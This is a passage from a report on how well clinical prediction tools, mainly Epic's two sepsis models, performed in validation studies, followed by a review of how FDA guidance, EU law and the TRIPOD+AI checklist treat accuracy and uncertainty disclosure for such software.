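Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals. In 2018, it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. They counted a stay as flagged if the score ever reached 6.

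| | Hospital stays | Stays with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,971 | 843 | 12% |
| Not flagged | 31,484 | 1,709 | 5% |
| All | 38,455 | 2,552 | 7% |

Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its C statistic was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

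The Michigan team also found that the model was poorly calibrated. If the screen had shown a 12% risk of sepsis for a flagged patient and 5% for an unflagged one, doctors could have seen that most flagged patients did not have sepsis and that unflagged patients were still at risk. But recalibration doesn't change the order of the predictions, so it could not have helped doctors identify the 1,709 unflagged patients who had sepsis.

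One of the Michigan researchers raised a more basic objection, that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he called imprecise and not clinically meaningful (reported in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). An interval around a patient's score would have described the risk of receiving a billing code rather than the risk of having sepsis, and with enough training data it would have been narrow.

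The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help, and stating its uncertainty would not make it earlier. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whose doctors did not give them antibiotics in time.

The model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports C statistics from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

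Uncertainty estimates might have helped most here. A system that compared each patient with its training data, as COMPOSER does, could have deferred on some of the unfamiliar ones. However, a hospital could have discovered more directly that the model worked badly on its patients by running it on past records before switching on the alerts.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and Epic can tune it to each hospital's past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the sites, the study set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

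| Health system | C statistic | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had C statistics from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version did better at every site. Repairing the model and tuning it locally improved it a great deal, although it still produces a single score with no statement of uncertainty.

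The same score can still mean different things at different hospitals. A hospital that needed Michigan's threshold of 14 but copied Emory's 37 would miss many more cases. Calibrated probabilities would make scores easier to compare, but each hospital would have to check the calibration on its own patients.

Most alerts are still false. At Michigan, 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. That may be acceptable if missing a case is more than about seven times as bad as an unnecessary check, because acting on every alert is then better than ignoring them all. Showing the 13% chance of sepsis with each alert would help a nurse understand this tradeoff, but it wouldn't reduce the number of alerts, and staff who see too many may stop responding.

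The last column shows the effect of leaving out unreliable scores. Epic found that scores varied a lot in the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and recommended excluding them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching only about 42% of all cases. An uncertainty estimate might have flagged the same early scores, but those patients would still have needed a blood test or a doctor's attention.

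Even these results may be too favourable. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one. In the systematic review of Epic's tools, the sepsis model had a pooled C statistic of 0.65. Epic replied that the reviewed studies mostly covered its first-generation models, according to Vaidya, a health technology journalist. That is a fair defence of the new version, but it doesn't help patients in hospitals that still use the old one.

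Nobody tested Watson or either sepsis model both with and without calibrated uncertainty, and there seems to be no such comparison for any other deployed recommender. The verdicts here are therefore judgements about what would have happened. They suggest that missing uncertainty was a secondary fault in both systems, and that better testing would have exposed more of the errors. They provide little evidence about a well-tested recommender that is wrong about a few unusual patients, because such failures are rarely investigated.

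### One recommendation or several under US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information such as test results, patient records and guidelines.
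3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's guidance on how it interprets the law is not binding, so developers can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) took a strict view of the third condition. A ranked list of treatments was acceptable, but software that gave one specific treatment or diagnosis did not meet the condition, because the FDA saw this as directing the doctor instead of supporting them. The agency also warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options.

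FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations in January 2026. Under its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives a single specific output still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance drops the earlier warning about single answers but still discusses automation bias in urgent decisions.

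| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments | Meets the third condition | Meets the third condition |
| One specific treatment | Device | Device, but no enforcement if it is the only appropriate option |
| Long-term risk of heart disease | Device | No enforcement in the FDA's example |
| Sepsis alert | Device | Device |

The new policy depends on a judgement about uncertainty. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Doctors can often choose between several antibiotics, and the highest score doesn't show that only one is appropriate. In the first section's example, drug X came first by only 0.01. The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate", though for diagnoses it gives the example of alternatives that are "highly improbable". A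 developer would need reliable probabilities to show that an alternative is highly improbable.

The older policy encouraged developers to show several options, but under both versions a developer can meet the third condition with a ranked list that has no scores or intervals.

The fourth condition comes closer to dealing with uncertainty. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data and the test results, including any patient groups for whom performance varies or is untested. It also recommends that the output show the doctor "knowns/unknowns" for the patient, such as missing or unexpected data. In one example, software that suggests follow-up for lung disease from a patient's daily step count flags days with missing data and large swings between days. These flags help indicate how reliable one patient's result is, but they aren't a probability or an interval, and nobody has to check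 them against outcomes.

Another example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, closely resembles the recommenders this report covers. The FDA would treat it as a device because it doesn't give the doctor the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The FDA's reason is the missing evidence behind the ranking, not the lack of an error estimate. For Watson, disclosing this kind of information might have been more useful than reporting an uncertainty interval, because a doctor who learned that one or two colleagues had trained the system on invented cases would have had good reason to be careful.

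### AI devices and drug applications

Software that does count as a device may need the FDA's permission before sale. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the agency asks developers of AI-enabled devices to submit test results with confidence intervals, broken down by relevant groups of patients. These intervals show how precisely the developer has measured the device's average performance. For example, the C statistic at Michigan had a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.83, but a nurse there couldn't use that interval to judge whether one patient's score was reliable.

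A second draft from the same month covers AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It proposes that companies define the question the model will answer, assess the risk of a wrong answer, and then show that the model is credible enough for that use. The FDA would expect more evidence when the risk is greater. It acknowledges in the draft that the uncertainty in a model's output can be hard to quantify.

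Both documents are advice, but the FDA's recommendations carry more weight than their legal status suggests, because the agency can ask for more evidence when it reviews a product and can refuse permission.

### European law and TRIPOD+AI

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 is binding and covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It generally requires an independent body to assess such software before sale. The software must perform reliably for its intended use, and manufacturers of diagnostic and measuring devices must also state the limits of the devices' accuracy.

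The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. Developers must make these systems appropriately accurate and state the level of accuracy in the instructions. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret and override their output and stay alert to automation bias. For medical devices, these duties apply from August 2027 at the earliest.

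The Act doesn't explicitly require each recommendation to come with a probability, an interval or a prediction set, though a developer could argue that showing uncertainty helps doctors oversee the system. The overall accuracy figure in a system's manual is the same for every patient, however unusual.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for research papers about clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report the model's performance with confidence intervals and explain how they assessed measures such as calibration. Wong and colleagues followed an earlier version, TRIPOD, in their study of the sepsis model. Journals can require the checklist, but it isn't law, and it applies to the paper, not to what a doctor sees on a screen.

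None of these American or European texts requires a recommender to report its uncertainty for each patient. Riley and colleagues go further, recommending that prediction models indicate how uncertain each risk estimate is. The rules focus on testing and disclosure, where Watson and the first sepsis model mainly failed.

Early drug-target screening is largely outside all of these rules. The FDA's draft guidance on AI in drug applications excludes drug discovery, and the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. A company can use any model to choose which compounds to assay, because it has to test a promising drug in the laboratory and then in people before selling it. At the screening stage, the laboratory therefore decides whether to check a model's prediction that a compound has no off-target effects.
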